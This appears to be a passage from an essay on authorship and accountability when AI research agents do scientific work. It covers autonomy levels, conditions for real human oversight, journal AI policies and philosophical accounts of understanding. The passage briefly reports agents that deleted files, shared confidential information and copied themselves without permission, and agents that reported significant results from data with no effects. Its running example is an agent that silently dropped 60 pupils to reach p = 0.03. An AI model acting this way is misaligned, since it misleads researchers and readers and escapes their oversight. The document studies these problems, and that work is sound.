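A bigger weakness is that the author decides whether V is 1. One researcher might spend an hour reading the draft while another spends two days rebuilding the analysis from the original file, and both could declare the check complete. Stoyanov and Ilieva would reject the first declaration, since they treat a section with unexamined calculations as V = 0, but a reader who sees only the value cannot tell the two apart. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that human oversight is itself a verification stage whose reliability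 someone has to establish, and warns that otherwise the handoff to a person can make an unvalidated result look human-verified. Reporting only V = 1 could have this effect. Stoyanov and Ilieva suggest that future work could measure the quality of verification separately, while keeping V as a yes-or-no value.

The formula also leaves out guidance control. Stoyanov and Ilieva call it an "additional qualitative requirement", although their definition of V refers to a human-controlled check. Suppose an agent chooses a question, does the research and writes the paper, and a researcher then checks every claim thoroughly and signs it. A journal that asked only about V and R would accept the paper, even though no human directed the work.

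How much a final check can establish depends on the claim. A thorough check can be enough for a theorem, because a valid proof is valid however someone found it. The meaning of a p-value, however, depends on how the analyst chose the analysis, and rerunning the final code will not reveal that the analyst discarded 19 earlier attempts. For statistical claims, a check at the end therefore cannot fully replace control during the work. In either case, the signer may be able to defend the result but not explain why anyone pursued the question.

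### Where control moves from person to machine

The autonomy scale in the survey *AutoResearch AI* shows which parts of control people give up, and in what order.

| Level | Who directs the work | Who carries it out | Who checks and accepts results |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: human only | People | People | People |
| L1: human-led, AI-assisted | People | People, with AI help on tasks such as searching and drafting | People |
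| L2: human-verified, AI-executed | People set the agenda and decide which lines to pursue | AI does substantial parts | People |
| L3: AI-led, human-assisted | AI coordinates and people supervise | Mostly AI | AI routinely, with people handling exceptions |
| L4: AI-autonomous | AI | AI | AI, though institutions may still audit the work |

When people move from L1 to L2, they keep the authority to check the work but lose the knowledge they gained by doing it. A researcher who deletes 60 rows by hand knows that the rows are gone, but at L2 they know only if the system reports the deletion or they look. At L3, people also give up routine checking and most decisions about which results to reject and which directions to follow.

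The survey divides L2 into single operations, interactive workflows that people steer along the way, and pipelines that connect several stages before people verify the output. It classes HLER as an interactive workflow. The tutoring study is closer to a pipeline, since the researcher asked a question and received a paper.

The survey assigns each system the lowest level consistent with its demonstrated role. On that basis, it found in May 2026 that no field had convincing evidence of robust L3 or L4. The boundary has been moving since then. By September, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* was describing runs in which agents chose their own problems, a decision that people make at L2. It also cited the mathematician Terence Tao's description of a shift from scarce proofs to abundant ones.

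A laboratory can also leave L2 without deciding to, if its researchers keep signing off on work they no longer check. Stopping the checks does not make it L3, because an L3 system must produce scientifically credible results without routine human checks.

### Five practical conditions and the evidence for them

A rule that puts someone in control does not give them the means to exercise that control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon on what a general would have to assess before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its resistance to tampering, the operators' training and whether staff could switch it off immediately. They conclude that nobody should assume commanders can do all this just because official procedures require it.

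To have real control over AI-assisted work, a researcher needs authority, information, time, competence and the ability to stop the work. Information may be the hardest of these to provide at scale. According to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), most research has gone into improving autonomous agents rather than helping scientists inspect, interpret and steer the large collections of material the agents generate.

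Outsiders also have difficulty verifying control, because the ability to change the work may leave no trace if nobody uses it. A researcher who approved 50 papers without changing anything may have agreed with all 50 or been unable to change any of them. Evidence of control therefore has to come partly from tests and past interventions.

| Condition | What the researcher needs | Evidence an outsider could ask for |
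|---|---|---|
| Authority | The power to change the aims, reject a result or abandon the project, even close to a deadline | Written decision rights, and a past case in which the researcher's objection changed or ended a project |
| Information | Access to the original data, the code, every exclusion and the analyses the agent discarded | A copy of what the researcher saw when deciding, and proof that they could open the underlying files |
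| Time | Enough time to examine the work before the next decision is due | The times at which each request arrived and received an answer, and the researcher's workload that day |
| Competence | Knowledge of the field, the method and the agent's known faults | Relevant training, and results from a trial in which someone planted errors for the researcher to find |
| Ability to stop | A way to halt the agent and return to an earlier version | A log from a drill showing that every running task stopped and that the earlier version still worked |

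The tutoring researcher could have rejected the paper, and might well have had the time and competence to redo the analysis. But they did not know that 60 pupils were missing, so they had no reason to do either.

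## Human as final author: the argument for the rule and its gaps

The tutoring researcher had little control over the analysis, but a journal that publishes the paper will still expect them to take responsibility for it. The journal treats them as the paper's final author, whatever their part in the research. Most journals now apply this model to AI-assisted papers, and some of the most influential publishing bodies restated it in 2026.

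### The rules in 2026

In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI, Section V, to its recommendations. ICMJE tells authors not to list or cite an AI system as an author, and makes humans "ultimately responsible" for the accuracy of anything AI helped to produce. Authors must also credit the right sources, obtain any permissions and make sure that the text contains no plagiarism. In *Use of AI by Authors*, ICMJE reasons that authorship requires responsibility for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work, and a chatbot cannot be responsible for those things, so "humans are responsible" for any submission that involved AI.

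The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on ethical standards, had already taken this position in February 2023, soon after several papers named ChatGPT as a co-author. One reason COPE (2023) gave is that AI tools are "non-legal entities", so they cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. Authors are fully responsible even for the parts of a manuscript that an AI tool produced.

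Two of the largest publishers revised their policies in August 2026. *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026) prohibits assigning authorship or accountability to an AI system, which it lists in a red category of banned uses. Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* calls human accountability "non-transferable". It places data cleaning in an amber category, meaning that authors may use AI for it if they oversee the work, verify it and disclose it. Dropping 60 pupils would probably count as data cleaning, so Springer Nature would have let the agent do it but expected the researcher to check.

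Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* reserves authorship for humans because only they can perform an author's tasks, such as approving the final version. Zhang (2026) explains in *Updated generative AI policies for journals* that the company also wants a manuscript to reflect the authors' own analysis and interpretation. Its recommended declaration has authors name the AI tool, confirm that they "reviewed and edited the content as needed", and take full responsibility for the article. The tutoring researcher could sign this declaration in good faith after reading the draft and seeing nothing that needed editing.

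The reasons these bodies give fit together into one argument:

1. An author must be accountable for the work.
2. An AI system cannot be accountable.
3. So an AI system cannot be an author.
4. So the human authors answer for everything in the paper, including what the AI system did.

Steps 1 and 2 do establish step 3. Journals rely on step 4 when something goes wrong, and it has the weakest support.

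### Whether an author must be accountable

One defence of step 1 starts from the purpose of authorship. *Authorship and ChatGPT* argues that its core function is to assign someone responsibility for the existence and content of a text. Readers can then judge that person's record over time and know who should explain a doubtful passage. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* calls credit and accountability inseparable. In 2024, researchers found authorship guidelines on the websites of 145 leading US research universities, but only 61 (42%) explicitly linked the two.

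Levy pointed out that often nobody can vouch for the whole of a large medical study, and concludes that science has three options. It could stop requiring accountability, in which case some AI systems may already qualify as authors. It could enforce the requirement strictly, which would exclude AI systems but also a great many scientists, who might get a lesser status that Levy calls "authorship-lite". Many of the most important papers would then have no author. Or it could require each author to make a significant contribution and to answer only for that contribution. This would change current practice least, and AI systems would still not qualify as authors, because they cannot answer even for their own part.

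Fields other than medicine also have this problem. The blog post *What should it mean to be an author of a scientific paper?* (2023) discusses a policy under which authors "each individually take full responsibility", and doubts that this happens when a paper has thousands of authors, some of whom have never read it. *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which require an author to have contributed to "some components" of the work but to take full responsibility.

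Local responsibility is the most plausible of the three options, and ICMJE's text gives it some support. The committee expects authors to be accountable for the parts they did and to know which co-authors are responsible for the others. But this covers a whole paper only if every part has a responsible author. In the committee's example of a clinician who relies on a statistician, the clinician is responsible for the patients and the statistician for the analysis. If an agent replaces the statistician, the clinician is still responsible only for the patients, so nobody is responsible for the analysis.

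The argument for the rule therefore depends on shifting between two meanings of "accountable". If the word in step 1 means accountable for one's own contribution, step 4 does not follow, because no one is accountable for the agent's share. If it means accountable for the entire paper, step 4 follows, but so does Levy's conclusion that many human authors fail the test.

In effect, journals hold authors to a more lenient standard for work done by human colleagues than for work done by AI systems. This difference can be defended on the grounds that an author may leave the statistics to a colleague who will answer for them, but must take responsibility for an AI system's work because nobody else will. However, this is an additional rule with its own purpose, and it does not follow from the definition of an author.

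### Whether an AI system can be accountable

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) defend step 2 by separating causal agency from moral agency. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop causes the damage but is not morally responsible for it, because they cannot yet make decisions based on moral principles. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they helped cause it, are a moral agent and had a relevant duty.

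Resnik and colleagues hold that a moral agent understands its duties and has an inner motivation to fulfil them. They find too little evidence that current AI agents have the traits this requires, such as consciousness, self-awareness, a personal history and emotions like guilt. They acknowledge that the question is controversial, that some philosophers require less, and that later systems might qualify. But they argue that this possibility doesn't justify treating AI agents as moral agents now, just as the fact that an eight-year-old will be an adult in ten years doesn't justify letting the child vote.

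Journals can exclude AI systems from authorship without deciding whether they are conscious, because a retraction has no consequences for an agent. It can also be hard to identify the system responsible for an error. Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each agent a tracking number so that scientists can link errors to particular systems, but they note that updates make it hard to say when a system is still the same one. By the time a reader asks about an agent's choice, the developer may have replaced the version that made it.

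The legal reason in COPE's statement is easier to overturn, since legislatures could make AI systems legal persons, as they have with companies. Resnik and colleagues reply that legal status would not settle the ethical question. Publishing already treats legal status and ethical responsibility separately. A research group can put its collective name on a medical paper, but ICMJE still requires it to identify the members who take responsibility as authors. ACM does not allow collective authorship at all.

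Authorship of a scientific paper also differs from authorship in copyright law and inventorship in patent law. Moruzzi (2026), in *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, explains that copyright protects expression and patents protect technical solutions. The US Copyright Office refuses to register a work that no human created, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court upheld its refusal to register an image whose only listed author was an AI system, the "Creativity Machine". Moruzzi argues that a work a person made with AI's help may still have a human author. Resnik and colleagues report that US authorities have also refused to accept AI systems as inventors, and that courts have so far agreed. A company can own a patent but cannot be the inventor, yet it can be the legal author of a text it hired people to write. These legal rules don't determine who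 is accountable for a paper. If an AI agent wrote every sentence, the text might have no author under US copyright law, but the journal would still hold the person who submitted it accountable for all of it.

### Papers with no eligible author

Excluding AI systems from authorship can leave a paper with no eligible author. Resnik and colleagues imagine a scientist who gives a project to an AI agent. The agent plans the work, directs other agents and robots, and hires a few people for tasks the robots cannot do. Two weeks later it has a draft, which the scientist revises and approves before telling the agent to submit it. The scientist can also agree to be accountable for the paper, and so meets three of the medical editors' four authorship criteria. But the scientist may not have made the substantial contribution to the design, data or interpretation that the remaining criterion requires,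 in which case nobody qualifies as an author.

Resnik and colleagues do not think this justifies naming the agent. They would require people to contribute more, ideally from the beginning and at the important decisions. If the work is already finished, someone could audit the data, propose another interpretation or reproduce an experiment, though they consider this less than ideal. In the tutoring study, a data audit might well have uncovered the missing pupils. But a researcher who needs a contribution to qualify can choose the easiest one, and proposing another interpretation of p = 0.03 would not have uncovered them.

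Schuklenk (2026), a long-serving editor of the journal *Bioethics*, calls the whole difficulty a "pseudo-problem". *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* argues that editors have never been able to verify who wrote a manuscript and should judge the work itself. In Schuklenk's view, a journal needs a guarantor, meaning an identifiable person who warrants that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who accepts professional consequences if they are not. Submitting the paper makes that person accountable for it, however the text was produced. Universities and funders can investigate who deserves the credit if they want to.

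This rule is cleaner than the four criteria because it does not require anyone to pretend that approving a draft was a scientific contribution. It also suits bioethics, where most of the argument is on the page and a careful guarantor can check it by reading. Some authors now send Schuklenk's journal two or three article-length manuscripts a week. A guarantor working 40 hours a week on three manuscripts has about 13 hours for each, which might be enough to read an essay closely and look up its references.

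An empirical paper is different because it reports work done outside the text. Every sentence in the tutoring paper could be accurate, including the one that gives p as 0.03, and the paper could still mislead its readers. The guarantor would have to investigate how that number was produced. Schuklenk can fairly set aside who wrote the prose, but what happened to the data is part of the content a guarantor vouches for.

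### From "the AI cannot answer" to "the human can"

ICMJE reasons that humans are responsible because a chatbot cannot be. But one party's inability to bear responsibility does not by itself make another party responsible. In Resnik and colleagues' gift shop example, the parent is responsible for the plate the child broke because the parent had a duty to supervise the child and did not. If the child had broken it on a nursery school outing, the parent would not be responsible, although the child would be just as incapable of bearing responsibility.

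A researcher's responsibility for an agent's choice likewise has to rest on something the researcher did or should have done. Most cases provide ample grounds. The tutoring researcher, for example, set the agent to work, could have counted the pupils, and chose to submit the paper. These grounds for holding the researcher accountable would be just as good if AI systems were accountable too.

Resnik and colleagues also argue that the people who use agents must take responsibility, because it would be morally indefensible to leave a "responsibility gap" in which nobody is responsible when an agent fabricates data. This is a strong argument for having the rule, but it shows only that someone ought to answer for the agent's work, not that the person the rule selects is able to. Similarly, a hospital can list a new doctor as the person to call about a patient even if the doctor has never seen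 the patient's notes.

"Humans are responsible" is true if it means that a journal will hold them to account, but a rule cannot make them able to give reasons for the work when asked. Resnik and colleagues concede that when agents act autonomously, researchers "might not know all the details", but conclude that a human should take responsibility anyway because people still operate the agents. That is a reasonable ground for accountability, but a person can operate an agent without being able to explain what it did.

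*Owning what one did not make* calls one form of this problem an "authorship legitimation deficit", which occurs when naming someone as an author implies more than their experience of the work, or their contribution to it, can support. Holding someone answerable for the work requires grounds beyond naming them as an author. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes an essay that warns of a responsibility gap in science, where heavy reliance on agents may leave no human clearly responsible for errors. Publishing rules do at least make it clear whom to contact.

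The rule is also harsher than the one for human assistants. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that science does not usually hold laboratory heads fully responsible for the misdeeds of their students and staff. A student who fabricates data bears some of the blame, but if an agent does it, the researcher bears all of it. A researcher who replaces a student with an agent becomes accountable for more of the work and may know less about it, because the student might have mentioned the 60 pupils at a weekly meeting.

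*AI and authorship* would make human authors "solely accountable" for everything they submit, including whatever an AI system analysed or coded. "Solely" is too strong, because a developer may share responsibility for a flaw it knew about.

### Three duties for scientists who use agents

In addition to naming a responsible person, Resnik and colleagues say scientists must oversee AI research agents, disclose what the agents contributed, and be accountable for the research after publication.

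Resnik and colleagues argue that oversight means staying involved throughout the project. They advise treating an AI agent like a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, who will make mistakes and need criticism. They cite cases in which agents deleted files, shared confidential information and copied themselves without permission. One objection is that supervising every stage defeats the purpose of a machine designed to work alone. Resnik and colleagues answer that efficiency should not come at the expense of rigour and accountability, but they allow that some kinds of research, such as screening molecules or carbon dating, might one day become highly automated.

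Being accountable after publication includes answering other scientists' questions, sharing data and code, correcting or retracting the paper, and responding to allegations of misconduct. A researcher who only signed the paper could do some of this, such as sending a critic the data file or retracting the paper. But whether they can explain the missing pupils depends on how they supervised the work months earlier.

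The duty of oversight therefore does the most to close the gap in step 4, because supervising the agent gives the author a basis for answering questions about the work. It is also the hardest duty for a journal to confirm, because a manuscript looks much the same however closely its author supervised the agent.

### Uttering, composing and standing behind

What must a final author do if they need not write the text or do the analysis? Pennock, in *AI and Responsible Authorship*, answers that scientific authorship has less to do with writing a paper than with authorising it as a fair representation of the evidence. *Authorship without writing* compares people who use language models, under certain conditions, to the senior authors of large teams, who may guide a project and vouch for its integrity without writing any of the text.

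In 1981, the sociologist Erving Goffman drew a more detailed distinction, dividing the speaker of an utterance into three roles. The animator physically produces the words, the author composes them, and the principal is the party whose position the words express and who is accountable for them. In conversation, one person usually fills all three roles. When a politician delivers a speechwriter's text, the politician is animator and principal and the speechwriter is the author. When a lawyer reads a client's statement to the press, the lawyer is the animator and may also be the author, but the client is the principal.

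In *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026) apply these roles to academic papers. They rename Goffman's author the "designer", because in ordinary usage an author is also the principal. In their model, people and AI systems can share the design of a text, but the principal must be human. A final author is a principal in this sense.

The table adds a role that Goffman did not need for speech, that of whoever did the research.

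| Role | Politician's speech | Ghostwritten report of a drug trial | Tutoring paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers the words (animator) | The politician | The physician who submits it and the journal | The researcher who submits it and the journal |
| Composes the words (designer) | A speechwriter | A hired writer | The agent |
| Stands behind the words (principal) | The politician | The physician named as author | The researcher |
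| Did the research | Perhaps the politician's staff | The trial team | The agent |

O'Driscoll and McGreal expect the principal to determine the "core meanings, arguments, and findings" and to stand by them. A politician normally has a position before the speechwriter starts, but the tutoring researcher started with a question and learned the answer from the agent's draft. They can stand by the finding, but they did not determine it and can't say how the agent did. Learning from a draft is acceptable, and O'Driscoll and McGreal point out that writers often discover what they want to say by writing. But those writers have seen the alternatives they rejected, while the tutoring researcher never saw the analysis with all 1,000 pupils.

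The senior-author comparison has a similar limit, because no colleague did the agent's analysis and can defend it. The author needs some other basis for vouching for it, and must at least understand it well enough to justify the particular claims they sign.

O'Driscoll and McGreal also count publishers as principals. They argue that when the BBC cut a phrase from a recorded lecture by the historian Rutger Bregman in 2025, it became jointly accountable for the broadcast version. They would hold authors accountable for the truth and originality of a paper, and publishers for the quality of peer review and the editorial process. Making publishers answer for every claim could discourage them from printing anything controversial. Under their division of responsibility, the journal might have to explain why nobody there asked how many pupils the study began with, though it would not have to explain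 the 60 pupils.

### Ghostwriters and honorary authors

Scientific papers named authors who had done little of the work long before AI agents existed. A ghost author contributes substantially to a paper without being named, like a writer whom a drug company hires to draft a physician's article. An honorary author is named without having contributed enough, like a department head whom staff add out of deference. Both remain common. In *Responsible and equitable authorship must become the new normal*, published by LERU, a group of European research universities, Inge Lerouge calls bad authorship practices "a very persistent problem".

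Authors may hire a writer if they say so in the acknowledgements, where ICMJE also wants them to report AI help with writing. Secret ghostwriting conceals who shaped the paper and can make the wrong person answerable for it. Levy cites the philosopher Kukla, who observes that ghostwriters sometimes seem no worse placed to take responsibility for a paper than its official authors. Investigators who discover a ghostwriter can interview someone who remembers the work and has a reputation at stake.

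Some commentators call an uncredited AI tool a ghost author. Resnik and colleagues reject the term because it assumes that a tool has the rights and responsibilities of a person. A separate objection is that journals should drop rules about who produced a text because nobody can reliably detect AI writing. Resnik and colleagues answer it by pointing to ghost and honorary authorship. Editors could never reliably tell a clinical investigator's prose from a hired writer's, but this did not make ghostwriting acceptable.

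For a researcher who only approves an agent's work, honorary authorship is a more uncomfortable comparison than ghostwriting. Full disclosure removes the concealment that makes ghostwriting objectionable, but the researcher still has not contributed to the work. Openly crediting an agent with the design, the analysis and the draft may make this easier to see.

ICMJE makes authors, not editors, collectively responsible for ensuring that everyone listed meets all four authorship criteria, and refers disputes they cannot settle to their institution. In a human team, a junior colleague who did the analysis may complain about an honorary author, though many will not dare to. A researcher who works only with an AI agent decides alone whether they qualify as an author, and has no colleague who might object.

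## Understanding a claim well enough to answer for it

A rule that authors must "understand" their papers has to specify what they need to understand, and how well. No journal would object if a researcher compared two averages with a t-test, a standard statistical method, without being able to derive it. Being unable to say why 60 pupils are missing from the comparison would be a much more serious problem, even though in both cases the researcher relies on something they did not work out themselves.

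### Authorial warrant

Contributors need what Mirończuk calls authorial warrant, the ability to understand, justify and defend a claim. They need it only for claims within their own contribution, which avoids Levy's objection that often nobody can answer for the whole of a large study.

In practice, a contributor understands a claim well enough if they can reconstruct the reasoning behind it without treating the model's output as sufficient justification. Suppose a reviewer asks the tutoring researcher why p is 0.03. "That is what the agent's analysis gave" would not show this understanding. A better answer would be that the analysis excluded 60 pupils who changed schools in the autumn and hardly attended, that attendance records confirm this, and that p is 0.09 with them included. The researcher does not have to be able to write the code unaided, because Mirończuk does not require people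 to be able to produce delegated work from scratch.

Warrant doesn't guarantee that a claim is true, since someone can reconstruct an exclusion and still be wrong to make it. Responsibility also requires more than warrant, because an author who can defend every claim in a paper might still refuse to correct an error. But Mirończuk considers warrant necessary, and contrasts research with the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of "distant writing", in which a person specifies and curates a literary work that a model writes. Designing and approving the text may be enough to answer for a novel, but not for a scientific claim.

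Mirończuk suggests testing warrant by questioning authors in person, without AI, about their evidence, assumptions and methods, but acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that this works or that it would be fair across fields and career stages.

### Routine and cognitive delegation

Authors do not need to reconstruct everything a model did for them. Mirończuk distinguishes routine delegation, such as formatting or language editing, from cognitive delegation, in which authors use a model's output in deciding what to claim or how to support it.

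Whether delegating a task is routine can depend on how the researcher uses the result. Suppose the tutoring researcher asks a model for earlier studies and gets 40 references. If the researcher treats them as candidates, assesses each study independently and runs a proper literature search where completeness matters, the delegation is routine. If the researcher takes the 40 to be the whole literature and writes that no one has studied pupils who change schools, the model's output has in effect determined what the paper says about the field. Checking that all 40 studies exist would not reveal the problem, because a relevant study may be missing from the list.

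Authors may delegate cognitive work to AI, but they have to evaluate the result in a way that suits the task. For each of six common research functions, Mirończuk lists the risks, suitable checks and questions that authors should be able to answer about their own work.

| Delegated function | Typical risk | Suitable check | Question for the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and editing | The meaning shifts | Compare the versions | Do I accept the change in meaning? |
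| Searching the literature | Invented or missing sources | Check each citation against its source, and consult primary evidence where the claim needs it | Do I know why this literature matters? |
| Programming and analysis | Faulty code or assumptions | Review and test the code, and compare results with reference data | Can I explain the procedure? |
| Interpretation | Adopting someone else's frame | Consider other readings | Can I defend this reading without appealing to the model? |
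| Choice of method | A hidden shift in the results | Give a defensible account of the choice | Why does this method suit the question? |
| Conceptual framing | The model takes over the research question | Reconstruct the assumptions oneself | Is this still my question? |

The missing pupils belong in two rows of the table, programming and method. A code review would confirm that the program removed 60 rows of data without a bug, which is enough under programming. The question under method is whether the pupils should have been removed, and a researcher who thinks of the task as "data cleaning" may never ask it.

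### What scientists take on trust

Scientists have always accepted some results they could not have defended themselves. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that this is rational. Suppose an expert has evidence for a claim, and a layperson has none and might not be able to follow the expert's. The layperson can still have good reasons to believe that the expert did the necessary inquiry. Although those reasons concern the expert rather than the claim, Hardwig thinks they justify believing the claim. Laypeople who insist on working everything out for themselves will usually end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

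Scientists are often laypeople within their own fields. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which measured how readily high-energy photons produce "charmed" particles. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. One group of 40 people then spent about 60 person-years analysing about a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how the team got a particular number in the paper.

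Like the tutoring agent, the physicists left out some observations. They found 47 charm events but based their result on the 37 that met their selection rules. An author who could not explain why the other ten were excluded could refer a critic to a colleague who could.

Hardwig says such cases can be described in two ways: either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the community knows it, so each author may say "we know" but not "I know". Both descriptions require the chain of appeals to authority to end with someone who has the evidence. In the tutoring study, the researcher appeals to the agent, and no person comes after the agent in the chain.

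### Whether trust in a colleague carries over to a model

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that researchers cannot trust an AI agent as they trust a colleague. If they could, the chain could perhaps end with the agent. Many philosophers hold that scientific collaboration depends on trust, which is more than reliance. A climber relies on a rope and is disappointed if it breaks, but a colleague who fabricates data betrays the people who trusted them. Trusting a colleague is reasonable partly because the colleague can take responsibility and because institutions check on scientists' conduct.

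This account also covers instruments, as long as somebody understands them. A biologist who does not know how a microscope works can trust the people who designed it. But the calculations inside many machine-learning systems are too fast and complex for anyone, including the developers, to follow. Koskinen concludes that nobody can take full, informed responsibility for such a system, so scientists who rely on it have no one to trust in the relevant sense.

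Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies that scientists can rely on an opaque system without this kind of trust if its reliability is well established, and gives the example of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. The argument is convincing for AlphaFold2, because researchers can compare its predictions with structures measured in laboratories, but less convincing for the tutoring agent. Nobody has a list of correct exclusions to check the agent's decision against, and an agent that writes excellent code may still be bad at leaving an inconclusive result alone. Hardwig allows laypeople to refuse to defer to an expert whose interest in the outcome may bias their testimony. In experiments by Gunsilius and colleagues, agents reported significant results from data with no effects, which gives researchers a comparable reason for caution, even though an agent has nothing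 to gain.

An opaque system can also produce work that people can inspect. A colleague's thinking is partly hidden too, and Koskinen notes that researchers' thought processes are not fully transparent even to themselves. Others can check a colleague's work because the colleague writes down the steps. An image classifier that labels a scan may give only the label, but the tutoring agent's code contains a line that removes 60 pupils, and anyone who finds that line can judge whether the exclusion was justified. The tutoring researcher's ignorance is therefore harder to excuse than the physicists', because the researcher could have understood the exclusion in an afternoon, while none of the 99 authors could have repeated 60 person-years of analysis.

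### Tests of human understanding and human direction

Both sides of this dispute ask when scientists may rely on AI. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) ask what would be lost even if relying on it were perfectly safe. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. They say people should use its answers, but science would no longer serve one of its indispensable aims, which is durable and collective human understanding of the world in the service of human ends. They deliberately assume that AI is more accurate and less biased than human researchers, so better models would not weaken their argument.

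They derive two tests for delegating a research task to AI:

- **Human understanding:** the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so in future.
- **Human direction:** accountable people must continue to judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

The understanding test helps explain the difference between the t-test and the missing pupils. Statisticians can explain the t-test to anyone who asks, but no one can explain the pupils' exclusion until somebody looks into it. Few researchers could compute by hand what their statistical software computes, but when they stopped doing such work, there were usually specialists and toolmakers who understood it and whom others could question. Heidari and Mohseni accept dependence on human experts for the same reason.

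One objection is that people could die if slower, human-led science finds a cure later than AI would. Heidari and Mohseni answer that doctors may use a treatment that works in clinical trials before anyone can explain it, as they did with general anaesthesia for more than a century. They concede that explaining treatments that already work takes money away from finding new ones.

Heidari and Mohseni's understanding test concerns the community's grasp of a claim, but authorial warrant depends on the contributor's, so a claim can meet one standard and not the other. If an author publishes a standard analysis they cannot follow, thousands of readers could explain it, but the author still cannot answer for it. A journal with a question about the paper needs the author to understand it. Heidari and Mohseni partly close this gap by requiring a named author to answer for each conclusion. They would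 test authors in talks, examinations and replies to reviewers, where others can see whether the authors can defend the work without AI.

They also recommend that papers label each source as a "core reference" if the authors read and understood it, or a "skimmed reference" if they only consulted it. With the 40 studies on tutoring, readers would then know which ones the argument could safely rest on. They advise researchers to interpret their results before asking an AI system for other interpretations. Mirończuk cites an experiment by Wong and Qiu that gives this advice some indirect support. In it, people who developed their own ideas before turning to ChatGPT did best on a later creative task without it, although the result may not extend to research.

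Heidari and Mohseni's own paper shows how much authors might delegate and still keep warrant. Heidari wrote the thesis, the outline and the first draft without AI. Claude later suggested wording for the two tests, which Heidari adopted with minor changes, and identified four of the main objections the paper answers. Claude's contribution probably counts as cognitive delegation, but it is acceptable on Mirończuk's account if the authors can defend the tests themselves. Heidari presented the paper to colleagues and revised it in response to their questions, which is better evidence of that ability than a statement about which parts Claude drafted.

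### Feeling that one understands

An author may wrongly believe that they understand a claim. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes three such illusions. In the illusion of explanatory depth, people think they can explain something in more detail than they can. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those that suit AI tools. In the illusion of objectivity, they think an AI tool has no standpoint, or represents all standpoints, when it reflects its developers and training data.

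The illusion of explanatory depth is the one that matters most when answering for a claim, and it predates AI. Messeri and Crockett cite an experiment in which people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon more highly after learning that scientists understood it. More accurate models would not remove the illusion, because it comes from people mistaking someone else's knowledge for their own, and more convincing models might make it worse.

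Later experiments have tested this with chatbots. Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, asked 102 university students everyday questions such as how a zip works. One group put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned prepared explanations. Another group read the same explanations on a screen, and a control group received nothing. The students rated how well they could explain each answer, wrote an explanation, and then rated what they had written. Ratings generally fell, and the drop was largest in the chatbot group, about half a point more on a seven-point scale than in the group that read the same text. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on the same experiment, reports that the chatbot group's explanations were also less accurate.

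Other studies have found similar results. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared chatbot designs in a study of 85 participants and found that people using a standard chatbot felt they understood the material well but learned the least. A version that gave guided hints produced the largest gains. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people who labelled text with AI assistance reported understanding the task better than people without it, but failed checks of their understanding at a similar rate.

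AI does not always have this effect. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points above the 56.3% baseline on a test they then took without it, and kept about three-quarters of that gain a week later. They also estimated AI's effect on their scores fairly accurately. Students who mainly asked for explanations kept their gains, while those who had AI write for them produced slightly better essays at first but lost that advantage once they had to work alone.

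None of these participants were scientists answering for their own research, and experts may be better at noticing gaps. Still, the zip experiment is a reason to have researchers reconstruct a claim rather than sign a statement that they understand it. The students lowered their ratings only after trying to write an explanation. A researcher who reads an agent's draft, finds it clear and confirms that they understand it is in the same position as the students before they tried to write one.

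### A correct proof that its author cannot explain

Mathematics is a harder case, because an author can be certain of a result without understanding why it holds. Heidari and Mohseni note that in October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, many of them with versions for the proof checker Lean. Lean checks that each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and definitions, so it can confirm that a proof is correct even if no one understands it.

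Suppose a mathematician gives an AI system an open conjecture and gets back a 40,000-line proof that Lean accepts. Assume that the formal statement matches the conjecture, which has to be checked separately. After a month of studying the file, the mathematician can follow any single line but cannot explain why the argument works, and neither can anyone else. The mathematician publishes the result as sole author, and readers ask questions about it.

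| Reader's question | Can the author answer it? |
|---|---|
| What does the theorem state? | Yes. |
| Why should I believe it? | Yes. Lean accepted the proof, and the reader can run the check again. |
| Where did the proof come from? | Yes. The author can name the AI system and give the instructions. |
| What is the main idea? | No. |
| Does the theorem need its third assumption? | Perhaps. If Lean still accepts the proof without the assumption, the theorem does not need it. If Lean rejects the proof, this proof needs it, but another might not. |
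| Whose earlier ideas does the proof use? | In part. The author can list the theorems that the file cites, but may not recognise an uncredited idea. |
| Would the method solve a related problem? | No, except by asking an AI system to try. |

The author can answer for the claim that the conjecture is true without having to trust the AI system. People designed the proof checker, understand how it works and can take responsibility for it, so Koskinen's argument about opaque instruments applies to the system that found the proof but not to the checker. Hardwig's chain also ends, as it should, with people who have evidence that the conjecture is true.

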